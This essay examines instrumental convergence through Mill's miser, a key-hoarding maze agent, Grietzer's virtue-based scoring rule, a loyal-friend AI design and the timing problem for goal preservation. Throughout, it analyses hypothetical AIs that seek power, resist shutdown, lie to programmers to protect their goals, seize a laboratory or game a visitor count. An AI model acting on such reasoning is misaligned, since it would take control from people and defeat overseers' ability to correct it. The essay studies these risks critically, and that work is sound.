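Several of plex's readers doubted that human subgoals are agents. They think a person has one planning system, which works toward one goal at a time, while the other goals compete for its use without making plans against each other. For example, someone who wants a pizza but is trying to save money may feel tempted to order it quickly, before he notices the price. On this view, the person himself is briefly planning to get the pizza and avoid noticing the price, and his desire for pizza is not a separate planner.

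In a discussion of Byrnes's essay, Wentworth argued that the danger of uncontrolled subgoals gives a reason for optimism. A general intelligence probably solves problems by breaking them into smaller ones. If the part working on one subproblem could take over the parts working on the others, the system would be bad at anything complicated. A powerful AI must therefore have some way to keep its parts from manipulating each other, and researchers might learn from it how to keep an AI from manipulating people.

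Byrnes tested this by imagining someone who wants to look nice this evening and has a wet wool sweater. The dryer's hottest setting would dry it in time but shrink it. Byrnes thinks people avoid this mistake without any truce between parts of the mind, because they keep the evening's plans in the background while they think about drying. Wentworth replied that people quite often lose track of the larger goal and optimise for the subgoal in ways that don't serve it. Byrnes agreed, but added that someone who ruins the sweater will notice and do better next time.

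Even if Wentworth is right about how the parts of a mind must treat each other, the result would apply only to parts that share a goal, just as the cook's good manners applied to his colleagues. Byrnes's answer also depends on the person still having the original goal. The sweater's owner can learn from her mistake because she still wants to look nice. A miser who no longer cares about anything money can buy won't notice a failure, because by his present standards he is doing very well.

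### Money that outlasts its purpose

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill described how a miser comes to value money for itself. Mill thought that money is originally no more desirable in itself than a heap of shiny pebbles, and is worth only what it will buy. Yet many people want to have money more than they want to use it, and this desire can keep growing as their other desires fade. Money was a means to happiness and has become part of what they think happiness is. Mill said the same of power and fame, although these also give some pleasure directly.

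Mill used the miser to answer an objection to his claim that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end. Critics had argued that people also desire virtue for its own sake. Mill replied that virtue, like money, can become part of a person's happiness. A trader who is honest at first because it is good for business may end up unwilling to cheat even when he could do so safely. The process that produces misers can therefore also produce people we trust, and Mill thought the love of virtue did other people far more good than the love of money.

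Giving money even a small final value can greatly increase how much of it an agent collects. Suppose an agent needs 100 units of money for a project. If it values money only as a means, unit 101 is worth nothing to it, so it stops at 100. If each unit also has a final value of 0.1, the agent keeps collecting as long as another unit costs less than 0.1, and it never stops if the cost always stays below that. If the *n*th unit costs *n*/10,000, it stops at about 1,000 units, ten times what the project needs.

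An agent with no love of money may still have a good reason to collect more than 100 units. Suppose the project is worth 50 and has a one-in-ten chance of costing 120. The extra 20 units are then worth 0.1 × 50 = 5, or 0.25 each, which is more than the love of money would add. But the agent stops at 120. An observer who sees it collect its 110th unit can't tell whether it is a miser or just careful. Caution would be an unlikely reason to collect a 900th.

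The miser is also less willing to spend. If it spends 100 units on the project, it loses 100 × 0.1 = 10 in final value. It will still fund a project worth 50, but it will abandon one worth 8 and keep the money, even if that project was its only reason for starting to collect. An agent that values money for its own sake may therefore gather more power than other agents and do less with it.

The love of money would make much less difference to a paperclip maximiser, for which another unit of money is always worth something. It matters most for agents whose other goals are modest. The guardian of Diana's dress had at most 0.02 to gain from any amount of power. If it also came to value each unit of money at 0.1, one extra unit would be worth more to it than making the dress perfectly safe.

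### Are ends only the goals that came first?

Mill assumed that a person starts with ends and means, and that some means later become ends. Plex was replying to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who thinks means become ends so routinely that the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals is confused.

Ngo compares goals to genes. The genes for chlorophyll hardly ever change in plants, because they evolved early and so many later genes depend on them that it would be very hard to replace them without breaking something. A biologist could call these genes "terminal", meaning that evolution is for passing them on, and call the rest "instrumental" because they help. These labels would make good predictions, since the other genes do evolve in ways that help to pass the chlorophyll genes on, but the chlorophyll genes have no special status. Ngo thinks human values grow in a similar way. A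 child has a few early values and finds strategies for satisfying them. The strategies become entrenched, then give rise to further strategies. An observer can describe the result by saying which goals override which, and which ones the person could most easily replace, without calling any of them terminal.

This would change the usual picture of a powerful agent's future. On Bostrom's view, an agent might spend a very long time acquiring galaxies before turning them into whatever it values. If Ngo is right, its values would develop while it acquired the galaxies, and it might end up with richer goals that satisfied the original ones and much else.

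The strongest reason to keep the distinction is that beliefs affect means and ends differently. Someone who eats spinach only because she thinks it is healthy will stop if she learns that it isn't, while someone who eats it for the taste isn't relying on that belief. The first person can also be mistaken in wanting spinach, if her belief about its effects is false. We can test whether a desire depends on such a belief regardless of which goal came first or how many other goals have developed around it. The test can give an intermediate answer, as when a retired banker cares about money less than he used to but still more than its usefulness to him explains. The distinction is then a matter of degree in his case, but it still makes sense.

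People don't always come to value a strategy for its own sake. Many work for decades in jobs they never come to love, and would leave if they won the lottery. People also sometimes love something the first time they try it, before it has served any purpose.

One reply to Ngo is to compare a mind with an organisation. The founders hire people to help them, and those people hire others, until there are six layers of management. The leaders can dismiss someone who stops being useful, but this is sometimes hard, and the staff's habits and ambitions may come to steer the whole organisation. A small research charity that grows into an enormous company will acquire new goals, such as making profits and beating its rivals. It is hard to see why the founders should welcome these goals. If they could keep all future resources devoted to the original purpose, with no downside, it seems that they should.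 On this view, people may develop as Ngo describes, but a more rational agent would come closer to Bostrom's picture.

Ngo doubts that such a button could exist. A mind may be unable to pursue a subgoal seriously without caring about it a little for its own sake, just as a company cannot hire employees without giving them some influence over its culture. The dispute depends on how large problems can be solved. For small problems, a machine can work out what to do directly from its goal, without forming new ones. If that is also true of very large problems, hardening is a defect that a capable agent could avoid. If large plans are manageable only when their parts have some independence, an agent cannot get anything big done without some hardening. Even then, an agent that foresaw the change might try to limit it, for the reasons Bostrom gives for protecting one's goals.

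### Spare keys and the love of power

Training can produce behavior that looks like a means hardening into an end, without any change in what the agent values. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent they had trained in a simple maze game. It got its reward for opening chests, each chest needed a key, and each key worked only once. Keys were scarce and chests were plentiful during training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers tested the agent in mazes with more keys than chests, it collected keys it had no use for.

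The agent was in the same position as someone who has never had more than 100 units of money. Wanting keys for the sake of chests and wanting keys for themselves led to the same behaviour throughout training, so nothing in the training favoured one over the other. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show that a means turned into an end. The agent may just have learned to head for keys without ever connecting them with chests. Spare keys in the training mazes would probably have discouraged the habit, because collecting them wastes time. A maze agent from 2022 is also a poor guide to language-model agents, which can reason in words about what a key is for.

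An AI is more likely to make this kind of mistake with power than with keys. If it trains on thousands of tasks, it may do better on most of them when it has more money, access or options. Training then rewards it for seeking power on most tasks, but for pursuing any particular goal on only a few. Alexander Turner, whose theorems concern power as a means, has since suggested that AI systems might come to seek power for its own sake.

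If agents came to value money and power for their own sake, those that began with different final goals would come to share one. Random drift in an agent's goals weakens its reason to gather resources for its later self. But if the drift is towards money and power, the later self will want them even more, so the prediction of power-seeking is stronger when the agent's ends are not fixed. To make that prediction, we need to know how the agent learns as well as how intelligent it is. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would do its best to avoid changing in this way.

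The philosopher Nick Land has defended the more radical view that only agents that pursue intelligence and growth as ends can survive open competition. He has a point, because an agent that wants only to grow can reinvest everything, while a paperclip maximiser must at some point use its wire to make paperclips. But the maximiser can put that off for as long as the competition lasts, and until then the two will behave alike. Competition selects agents by their behaviour, so it can't favour the one that wants growth until they behave differently. Competition would also eliminate Mill's miser, who won't invest his money because he can't bear to part with it.

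An agent that values power for its own sake behaves differently from one that values it only as a means when somebody else could do the job better. Suppose an AI controls a laboratory and has a 0.8 chance of finding a cure, which is worth 10 to it. Another team would have a 0.9 chance. If the AI wants control only for the sake of the cure, it hands over the laboratory, because that raises the expected value from 8 to 9. If control also has a final value of 2 for the AI, keeping the laboratory is worth 8 + 2 = 10, so the AI stays in charge. An AI that wants control only for the sake of the cure can still do harm, though. If the other team were running the laboratory and had only a 0.7 chance of success, the AI would take it from them, unless the drawbacks were too great or doing so conflicted with something else it valued.

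## A mathematician and a loyal friend: ends that restrict how they may be pursued

An AI that wants a laboratory only for the sake of a cure doesn't mind how the cure comes about. But some ends restrict how they can be pursued. A mathematician who wants to prove a theorem doesn't get what she wants by stealing a colleague's proof, and a man who wants to be a loyal friend can't become one by paying people to say he is.

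Agents like these care how they reach an outcome, so they don't fit the assumption of outcome-only evaluation. That assumption needs some limit on how much of the past counts as part of an outcome, and Peli Grietzer proposes one in a footnote to The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay on virtue and AI. The test compares two complete histories of the world that differ only in whether the agent performs a certain act. If the agent rates them almost the same, it cares about outcomes in the ordinary sense. A paperclip maximiser, for example, minds a theft of wire only if the theft affects the number of paperclips. The mathematician minds having stolen the proof even if nobody ever finds out and the same theorem appears in the same journal.

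### Practices

Grietzer argues that rational people don't have goals, and that rational AIs shouldn't either. He thinks people instead guide their actions by practices, such as mathematics, friendship, art and athletics. He takes the idea from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, whose *After Virtue* (1981) draws on Aristotle to criticise modern moral thought (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre*).

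For MacIntyre, a practice is a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. People who try to meet those standards achieve goods that belong to the activity itself. They also become more capable, and their ideas of what the activity is for develop. MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a child who only wants sweets, by giving him sweets for playing and more if he wins. As long as the child plays only for the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it, but once he plays for what chess itself offers, he gains nothing by cheating.

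Grietzer's slogan for this is "promote x x-ingly". An artist promotes art artistically, and someone who cares about honesty promotes honesty honestly. The slogan is meant to avoid having to describe an activity as only a means or only an end. Suppose two friends talk openly late into the night. If the talk matters only as a means to a closer friendship, it is hard to say what the friendship is good for, since close friends mostly go on to have more talks like this one. If the talk matters only in itself, the friends shouldn't care whether it brings them closer, but they do. Grietzer thinks the talk is part of the friendship, roughly as a note is part of a melody.

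Mathematics is his main example. In *What is good mathematics?* (2007), the mathematician Terence Tao lists more than twenty things the phrase could mean, including solving a major problem, inventing a technique, giving a clear explanation and finding an elegant proof. Mathematicians don't agree on how much each of these matters, and a field suffers if it pursues only one or two. It can fill with astounding conjectures that nobody has hope of proving, or spend decades polishing the proofs of old results.

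Tao also observes that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of other kinds. One of his examples is Szemerédi's theorem, which implies that any selection of a fixed percentage of the whole numbers, however small, contains evenly spaced sequences of any finite length. Endre Szemerédi's proof was extremely intricate, but it introduced a way of approximating huge networks by simple models, which turned out to have many unexpected uses. Hillel Furstenberg then looked for a completely different proof and found one using a distant branch of mathematics. That proof led to many further theorems.

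Grietzer argues that a mathematician ordinarily has no need to decide whether she is trying to do excellent mathematics or to bring about as much of it as she can, because among the things that count as doing mathematics, the most excellent is usually also about the best for the future of mathematics. He finds it artificial to say that mathematicians want as much good mathematics as possible and that insight is their means of getting it.

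There are exceptions. If a billionaire promised mathematics $100 billion on condition that the mathematician Jacob Lurie did some long division by hand, the long division would help mathematics more than any theorem, but it still wouldn't be excellent mathematics. Even so, Grietzer thinks the rough match between excellence and its effects makes a practice possible. His "material efficacy condition" requires that acts that fit the value well reliably tend to bring about more acts that fit it. Reckless stunts would presumably fail the condition, since the most reckless performers have short careers.

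Conquest passes this test fairly well. Each conquered province supplies soldiers and taxes for the next campaign, and generals learn by winning. An agent that promoted conquest by conquering would have the structure that Grietzer describes, so the structure doesn't make an agent harmless. It makes the agent's behaviour depend on which practice it follows, so an observer has to identify the practice before predicting that a conqueror will seek power or that a mathematician will publish.

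### When usefulness counts in a value's favour

People who value freedom often notice that free people also tend to be healthier, richer and longer-lived. According to Grietzer, people who follow practices treat these benefits as evidence that freedom is worth caring about for its own sake, because the benefits show that it is part of a whole whose parts support each other. A philosopher who likes to reduce values to a short list may instead conclude that freedom is only a means to health and comfort, and that counting it separately would count the same good twice.

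He thinks this explains how people defend what they love. A physicist who wants to show that quantum physics matters will often mention the technology that came out of it, without meaning that the physics is worth only as much as the technology. If usefulness counted against a thing's being an end, her argument would undermine her own view. Truth would be even harder to count as an end, since it is useful for almost everything.

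The two ways of reasoning would produce different behaviour if the causal link broke. Suppose a new drug gave people all the health and contentment that they now get from freedom. Someone who concluded that freedom was only a means would have no further use for it, but someone who took its effects as confirmation would probably want to keep it.

Effects can't be the only evidence, though, because money also makes more money. Grietzer agrees that the causal tendency is only a necessary condition. The practice must also produce things that look good apart from their effects, such as clear explanations and elegant proofs. But if usefulness to other good things is evidence that something is an end, then power has more evidence in its favour than nearly anything else, since it helps with almost every practice. Grietzer could reply that power is a resource for practices and not an excellence within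 one. An AI that reasoned his way would need to draw that distinction reliably, or it might come to value power as a miser values money.

### A rule with two scores

Grietzer turns the slogan into a rule for choosing between acts. The agent rates every act by how well it fits the value, for instance how kind it is or how good it is as mathematics. It then adds two scores:

*U*(*a*) = *f*(fit of *a*) + *g*(expected total fit of the agent's future acts, given *a*)

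Both *f* and *g* have an upper limit, and the limit on *g* is lower. So the agent will do something slightly less good now if that helps a great deal later, but will refuse to do something much worse now, however much it would help later.

Suppose a mathematician can earn up to 10 points for the act and up to 4 for the future.

| Act | The act as mathematics (up to 10) | Future mathematics (up to 4) | Total |
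|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a good theorem | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Writing a textbook | 7 | 3.8 | 10.8 |
| Seizing the country's computers | 0 | 4 | 4 |

She writes the textbook. It is a little less impressive than the theorem, but it will help her later work enough to make up for that. Seizing the computers would help her future mathematics even more, but it isn't mathematics, so she ranks it far below the other two.

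She leaves the computers alone because the act itself counts and because the future can't count for very much. If she cared only about the right-hand scores, she would take the computers, since 4 beats 3.8, just as the guardian of Diana's dress would take over a city to gain one hundredth of a point. And if the future score had no limit, a large enough number of computers might be worth 1,000 points, enough to outweigh the points for the act. If she is about to prove the theorem, doing something else can add at most 1.5 points to her future score, so she will sacrifice at most 1.5 points of quality today.

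This mathematician has a use for power and, to some extent, pursues it. She wants grants, good students and a reputation, and she gets them by doing mathematics. *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* (Grietzer 2023), an earlier statement of the rule, describes two routes to becoming a great actor. One is to become President of the United States first, since every director will then take your calls. The other is to start in a regional theatre and act well enough that better and better directors want to work with you. The second route brings skills and a reputation that are much less useful for other purposes than a presidency, but they are nearly all an actor needs.

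The rule also has a weakness that doesn't show up in the textbook example: it restrains the mathematician only while she has something good to do. Suppose she is stuck, and nothing she tries is worth more than 1 point now and 1 later. Seizing the computers then earns her 4 points, while carrying on earns at most 2. Whether she resists being shut down also depends on what else she can do. If she can go on proving her theorem until the power goes off, she earns 8 for the proof and nothing for the future, which beats the 4 she would get by resisting. But if people have already taken away her pen and paper, she earns 0 by accepting the shutdown and 4 by resisting, so she resists. Grietzer expects that good acts will almost always be available in a healthy practice, but an AI whose overseers are trying to restrict it may have very few.

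### Why accept the restriction?

Someone who cares about the future of science might wonder why she should limit herself to scientific means. Grietzer cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, who argued in *On Fraud* that scientists devoted to maximising truth would predictably resort to fraud. A scientist who is sure of her theory could spread it faster by inventing data, bribing editors or slandering her rivals. If she submits her work to journals instead, other people can find her mistakes. When scientists limit themselves to scientific means, they influence the future of science mainly through work that stands up to examination.

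This is a good argument, but a thoughtful outcome-maximiser could seemingly accept it. She might follow the rules of science because she knows her own judgement is unreliable. Grietzer replies that quantities like "the total amount of philosophical excellence" stop making sense outside the practice. If Aristotle's achievement is among the greatest in philosophy, should we fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece, so that each produces its own Aristotle? Should the copies count for less because they repeat each other? He thinks any answer would be arbitrary, and that a philosopher trying to write a good book never has to give one.

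The arbitrariness is a reason not to build a machine that maximises philosophy. It doesn't show that such a machine would hesitate, since training might give it some arbitrary answer that it could then act on very efficiently.

The restriction matters most for traits that people want in an AI for safety. Suppose an AI wants to maximize the total honesty of everything it will ever say. If its programmers are planning a change that might make it less honest, it has a reason to deceive them, because one lie could protect many later truthful statements. Grietzer gives a more extreme version, in which an AI wants to remain correctable by humans and violently remakes the world to stop anyone from making it less correctable. An AI that promotes honesty honestly would tell the programmers what it thinks of the change instead of deceiving them.

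### Where does mathematics stop?

All of this depends on giving the seizure 0 points as mathematics. If it counted as doing mathematics and earned 8 points, its total would be 8 + 4 = 12, higher than that of either the theorem or the textbook.

A mathematician working on a proof picks up a pen, turns pages and takes a bus to her office. Grietzer asks whether she is doing mathematics on the bus, or when she buys amphetamines to help her concentrate. An AI mathematician might open a programming tool, search for recent papers, and then harvest the Earth for computing power. Each step serves the proof, and it is hard to say exactly where the mathematics ends, so it isn't absurd to count even the harvesting as part of doing mathematics.

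The trouble is that an act's score depends on how we divide behaviour into acts. If "seizing the computers" is one act and "proving the theorem on them" is another, the first earns no points as mathematics. If "proving the theorem with all the computers in the country" is a single act, it may be a superb piece of mathematics. The convergence argument had a similar problem with outcomes, since its predictions depended on how much of the history an outcome included. With acts, small differences in scoring can decide what the AI does. The seizure ranks above the textbook as soon as it earns more than 6.8 points as mathematics. An AI that wasn't sure whether to give it 8 points or none would go ahead if it gave 8 a probability above 0.85.

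Grietzer concedes the problem, though he thinks that practices have fairly natural boundaries. A body has an inside and an outside even though it takes in food, and a practice may similarly have internal workings that differ from the outside help it needs. He suggests that the boundary is more stable when that help comes from what he calls support practices, such as building offices for mathematicians or treating injured athletes, which have their own standards. A good couples' therapist, for instance, is closely involved in a marriage without being part of it, and lets the couple decide what kind of marriage they want. The mathematician can then leave the job of getting computers to a procurement officer, whose standards of good work include paying for them.

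But a support practice can also affect people outside it. Grietzer imagines an AI therapist on Mars that treats one couple with perfect tact and harvests the Earth for computing power so that it can treat them even better. The ethics of couples' therapy has little to do with people on another planet.

### Kindness has no outside

Grietzer answers by adding virtues that apply to everything the agent does. Buying a computer or taking a bus isn't mathematics, but either can be done more or less kindly or honestly. He treats these virtues as practices that govern how an agent carries out all its other practices. A kind agent cares about how much kindness there will be in the future, but tries to increase it only by kind means.

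This would fix both weaknesses of the mathematician's rule, because an unkind act can lose points, whereas an act that isn't mathematics merely earns none. If kindness contributes between −10 and 10 points for the act and up to 4 for the future, seizing everyone's computers gets −10 for the act, since it is about as unkind as an act can be. Even if it counted as excellent mathematics and led to a great deal of kindness later, its total would be 12 − 10 + 4 = 6, less than the theorem's 10.5. On the day when she is stuck, the seizure scores −2 and she goes back to her desk.

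The outcome also depends heavily on the weights. If the seizure were only moderately unkind, with a score of −5, it would win by 11 to 10.5. Grietzer leaves for later the question of how different virtues fit together, but an engineer would have to settle it before relying on the result.

It also matters which virtues the agent has, because each of them rules out some ways of gaining power and leaves others open.

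| The agent acts | Ways of gaining power this rules out | Ways it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly | Fraud, secret copies of itself | Announcing a coup and then carrying it out |
| Peacefully | Force and threats | Buying everything that people need |
| Loyally | Betraying its friends | Robbing strangers for its friends |
| Kindly | Cruelty and exploitation | Running people's lives for their own good |

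Grietzer's list is longer and includes acting respectfully and accountably, which would help prevent the coup and keep the agent from running people's lives. An agent with all the virtues on the list would usually leave people in charge of their own affairs. To predict that, we need to know which virtues the agent has, not just that it cares about how it acts.

Deciding whether an act is kind also involves some of the same difficulty as deciding whether it is mathematics. The most frightening examples are easy, because nobody thinks harvesting the Earth is kind. It is less clear whether an AI would be acting kindly if it took over a hospital from managers whose mistakes were killing patients.

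### The loyal friend

Virtues of this kind might make an agent safe even if its designers got them slightly wrong. Mattmacdermott, a user of the forum LessWrong, raised this possibility in April 2025 in *is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue driven agents*. The post describes an AI that runs two loops. The outer loop tries to embody certain traits, such as being a loyal friend. When being a loyal friend requires organising a birthday party, an inner loop plans the party by choosing whatever will make it a success.

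Designers who aim for an AI that maximises human flourishing may end up with one that maximises something slightly different, and its best way to get as much of that as possible may be to take over the world first. A slightly wrong copy of a loyal friend might have no such reason to take over. Its mistakes might be as minor as calling too early or choosing odd presents. If agents that pursue outcomes need very specific goals to stay harmless, while agents that embody traits need very specific traits to become dangerous, then the convergence thesis covers only agents that pursue outcomes.

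One reply was that power is useful for virtue too, since an AI that wants to be an equal partner to everyone could gain a great deal of power and use it to enforce equality. But such an AI treats equality as a result to bring about, like a man who neglects his friends for thirty years so that he can be a magnificent friend in retirement. Under Grietzer's rule, the neglect scores nothing now and at most 4 points for the future, while an ordinary evening with a friend might score 8. mattmacdermott accepted that both kinds of agent are conceivable, and that which one to expect depends on why anyone would get a virtue-driven AI at all.

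Another commenter described a superintelligent child who wants as much candy as possible in the next ten minutes. The child won't try to conquer the world because there isn't time. The example shows that power-seeking is far from automatic, but it doesn't do much to explain why the friend wouldn't seek power, since the friend presumably cares about next year as well. If the friend doesn't take over the world, it must be because doing so would be a poor way to treat people.

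A more serious objection concerns hard tasks. A party requires only a cake and a room, but if the friend's friend is dying of a disease that no one can cure, the inner loop has a much bigger job and could use a laboratory, a lot of money and thousands of assistants. The commenter who raised this objection thought that convergence has strong implications only for difficult tasks, but that people will want AIs to do such tasks, including preventing other AIs from seizing power. mattmacdermott answered that the virtue might limit which plans the inner loop considers. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that the same is true of any subgoal, just as the cook who needed cocoa had to get it without ruining the rest of dinner.

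Limits of that kind protect only what the AI cares about in its outer loop. Loyalty to a dying friend does not protect the strangers whose laboratory the AI might take. Loyalty may also lead an AI whose friend is an ambitious politician to seek office on the politician's behalf, with more energy than a paperclip maximiser would.

### Can anyone build such a friend?

The two-loop design also assumes that the inner loop keeps serving the outer one. The same commenter noted that engineers who knew how to ensure this could probably build an AI that carried out limited tasks for people, and they might not need the virtues.

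A different commenter doubted that there is any general way to turn intelligence into virtue. To pursue an outcome, an agent can simply predict what each plan would lead to and choose the plan with the best result. Greater intelligence improves the predictions, so the same method works for a chess program and for a company. The commenter had tried hard to find a similar method for virtues but found nothing convincing. A programmer could write separate instructions for every situation that a loyal friend might face. This would avoid instrumental convergence, because the programmer could make any exceptions she liked, but the work would grow with the number of situations.

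Others replied that a virtuous person uses intelligence all the time. Aristotle's practical wisdom includes working out what will happen if you tell your friend the truth about his novel. This describes virtuous people fairly, but it doesn't explain how to build an agent that acts like them. Grietzer's rule comes closer, since an agent that can rate acts for kindness can choose the act with the best total. The rule doesn't specify where the ratings come from. When a commenter on the 2023 version complained that the idea was circular, Grietzer pointed to the formula. The formula isn't circular if the agent already has a way to rate acts for kindness, but then the agent's choice depends almost entirely on those ratings. Grietzer has since suggested that a language model could supply them during training, which is more plausible now than when the only alternative was to write rules by hand.

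The discussion also produced a good example of a virtue that is hard to express as an outcome, the habit of recording what happens. Suppose a machine has the habit of writing down how many people enter a building each day. If its designers instead give it the goal of making the written number match the real one, it can lock the door every morning and write "0". Power over the visitors is then useful to the machine, because keeping them out makes it easy to get the count right. A machine that just writes down what it sees gains nothing by locking the door. A utility function over complete histories could describe this habit, as it could describe any behaviour, but nobody would have arrived at that function by listing good outcomes.

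The doorkeeper example also shows that the habit alone isn't enough. If somebody smears paint over the window, a machine with only the habit will record that nobody came. To clean the glass, it also needs some goal of counting accurately, but that goal gives it some reason to control the things that make counting difficult. Grietzer's second score supplies this goal. It has to be large enough that the machine cleans the window but small enough that it doesn't lock the door.

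### Training for virtue

Richard Ngo, who doubted the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals, recommends in *Aligning to Virtues* (2026) that AI developers aim for virtues rather than good outcomes, strict rules or obedience. An AI that pursues good outcomes, he argues, has a reason to acquire power, which brings it into conflict with people who have other values and with people who share its values but don't trust it. An AI that follows strict rules is safer, but the rules will be too strict in some situations and too loose in others. An obedient AI will do terrible things for a terrible user, so people will struggle for control of it. Ngo would like politicians to have integrity, kindness and a sense of duty, and thinks AIs should have virtues too, although probably somewhat different ones.

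He sees virtues as more flexible versions of rules. Someone who obeys a rule against lying may still mislead people with carefully chosen truths, while an honest person tries to make sure others understand her correctly. He also thinks virtues are hard to argue away. Someone deeply committed to honesty can't talk herself into a white lie as easily as a person who judges every statement by its consequences. If that holds for AIs, a virtuous AI would be difficult to retrain for harmful purposes.

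Several readers disputed this, and one argued that virtues are unusually easy to reinterpret. People can call an attack justice because their opponent broke his word, or call ruling foreigners benevolence because the foreigners supposedly lack civilised virtues. According to this critic, an agent that cares about results has a reason to see the world accurately, since its plans fail if it fools itself, whereas an agent that cares about being benevolent may be content with a flattering description of what it does. History offers plenty of support for this worry, but the argument works best against people who want to think of themselves as kind. A kind person wants the other person to be better off, so she too has failed if she is wrong about whether he is.

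Another reader asked to whom the AI should be kind, and to what it owes its duty. Ngo believes that people agree about virtues more than about most other values. The critics answered that people agree on the words but disagree about how to apply them. Both may be right. People agree more readily that a certain politician is dishonest than that her policies are good, but partly because they are judging a familiar kind of person doing familiar things. They have had no time to form shared habits of judgement about a machine that could run a hospital better than its managers.

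One critic noted that people who have a virtue often feel they ought to spread it. Grietzer mentions a fuller form of his rule with a third score, for how well everyone else's future acts fit the value. An agent with this score has a reason to influence billions of people. If it promotes honesty, its honesty stops it from lying to them, but it could still put lie detectors in every home. If it promotes kindness, the lie detectors would count against the agent. The limit on the third score matters here too, because without it there would always be more people to improve.

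An agent can restrict its means without being indifferent to results. A committed consequentialist asked whether anyone would want the US Federal Aviation Administration run by an AI that was unshakeably honest and fair but didn't think hard about consequences, since what people care about is whether planes crash. Somebody replied that a superintelligent AI with no aim except preventing crashes would destroy all the planes, along with everyone who could build more. Both were attacking caricatures. A conscientious inspector cares very much about whether planes crash and thinks hard about how to prevent it, but she doesn't consider abolishing aviation a way of doing her job. This is mattmacdermott's design with an inspector in place of the friend.

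Another commenter argued that nobody can give an AI a virtue, because an agent has to choose its virtues for itself. That seems too strong, since children become honest largely through upbringing and nobody thinks less of their honesty for it. Ngo himself names a different drawback. Virtues leave an AI more room for judgement, he says, which makes it harder for developers to tell whether their training has worked. Some developers already train their models' character in roughly this way, and it will take experiments to find out how those models behave.

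The critic who wanted results at the FAA also predicted that virtuous AIs would lose. In a world with many powerful AIs, one that plays fair is at a disadvantage against one that will do whatever it takes. Grietzer's material efficacy condition implies that this disadvantage should be small in normal circumstances, but small disadvantages can build up. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other, by cheating, grows by 12 per cent. After forty years, the company that cheats is about twice as large as the other.

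Honest agents have an advantage too, because they can make agreements without spending much on guards and lawyers. Ngo thinks groups of virtuous AIs could cooperate in this way and reinforce each other's honesty. If cooperation added 3 points to the honest company's growth, it would overtake the cheat. But the honest AIs would first have to recognise each other, and a dishonest one would have a strong reason to pretend to be honest. One reader concluded that the proposal makes it more urgent to find ways to look inside an AI and check whether it has the virtue it appears to have.

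## An agent offered new ends: whether it must protect the ones it has

Ngo hopes that a virtuous AI would be hard to retrain. A paperclip maximiser should be hard to retrain too, though not because of its character. Suppose its engineers offer to make it want staples instead. It expects to make 100 more paperclips if it refuses, but only 5 if it accepts, all during the hour it takes to install the new goal.

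The standard argument is that the machine will refuse. It decides while it still wants paperclips, so it prefers 100 paperclips to 5. It may know that it would later be very pleased with its staples, but its present goal gives staples no weight. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* states the general argument that a machine that cares only about maximising its utility function will never choose an action that it can predict would alter that function.

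"Never" is too strong, because by the same reasoning the machine should accept if the engineers promised to make 200 paperclips themselves in return. Gallow gives a stranger example of an agent whose only goal is to press the left-hand button as often as possible. Pressing either button makes her want only to press the other, so she can keep her goal only if she never acts on it.

Keeping a goal is therefore a means like any other, useful in most circumstances but not all. Losing a goal, though, also changes the standards by which the machine judges the loss. If the machine loses its wire, it is worse off by its own standards because it still wants paperclips, whereas it won't mind having no paperclips if it loses its goal.

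### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that because of this difference, instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. A man who wants to get fit and takes up running is means-rational. If he asks whether fitness is worth the trouble, he is thinking about his ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality the way Southan and colleagues define means-rationality.

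The convergence thesis can appeal only to means-rationality, because it is about intelligent agents whatever their ends. A defender can't say that the machine should keep its goal because paperclips are worth wanting. He also can't say that changing the goal would make the machine's life go worse, since the thesis covers machines that have no well-being.

Applied to the paperclip machine, the argument has four steps:

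1. An agent violates means-rationality only if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has.
2. Until the new goal is in place, the machine wants paperclips and makes them as fast as it can, so it hasn't failed.
3. Once the new goal is in place, the machine makes no paperclips, but it doesn't want any, so means-rationality doesn't require it to make them.
4. There is therefore no time at which the machine fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

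Southan and colleagues claim only that an agent who drops a goal makes no mistake about means. They don't predict that machines will drop their goals, and they accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. Their claim has some plausibility. A woman who has signed up for a marathon but can't bear to train can make her plans consistent either by starting to train or by giving up the marathon. Nobody would call her irrational for giving it up.

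### Marian's wall

Southan defended the paper against critics in the comments on *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a LessWrong post about it. One critic simplified an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish the wall. She paints all day but doesn't press the button. According to the timing argument, she is never irrational. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one.

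Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will later lack the means to your goal. But they make an exception when the means you will lack is the goal itself, because by the time Marian fails to paint the wall, painting it is no longer her goal. The critic replies that someone is means-irrational as soon as she fails to take the necessary means, even if she has not yet failed to achieve the goal. If Marian had thrown away her paint on the first evening, she would have been irrational that evening, before she found the cupboard empty the next morning.

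The critic's reply is convincing, because the reason given for the exception would excuse too much. Suppose a father wants his children to have enough money after he dies, but he lets his life insurance lapse. When the money runs out, he will be dead and have no goals, so he will never fail to achieve a goal he has at the time. He has still acted irrationally, because he wants his children to be comfortable, not to avoid having unfulfilled goals, and Marian similarly wants a blue wall.

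Southan replied to several critics by questioning what it takes to have a goal. One thought that a goal without any desire to achieve it is hardly a goal. If you tell your boss that your goal is to finish a report you have no desire to finish, you are more or less lying. Another pointed to Gandhi, who cared about avoiding murder in a way that would have made him resist any change to his principles. Southan answered that a superintelligence might pursue a goal for its own sake without caring about it as people do.

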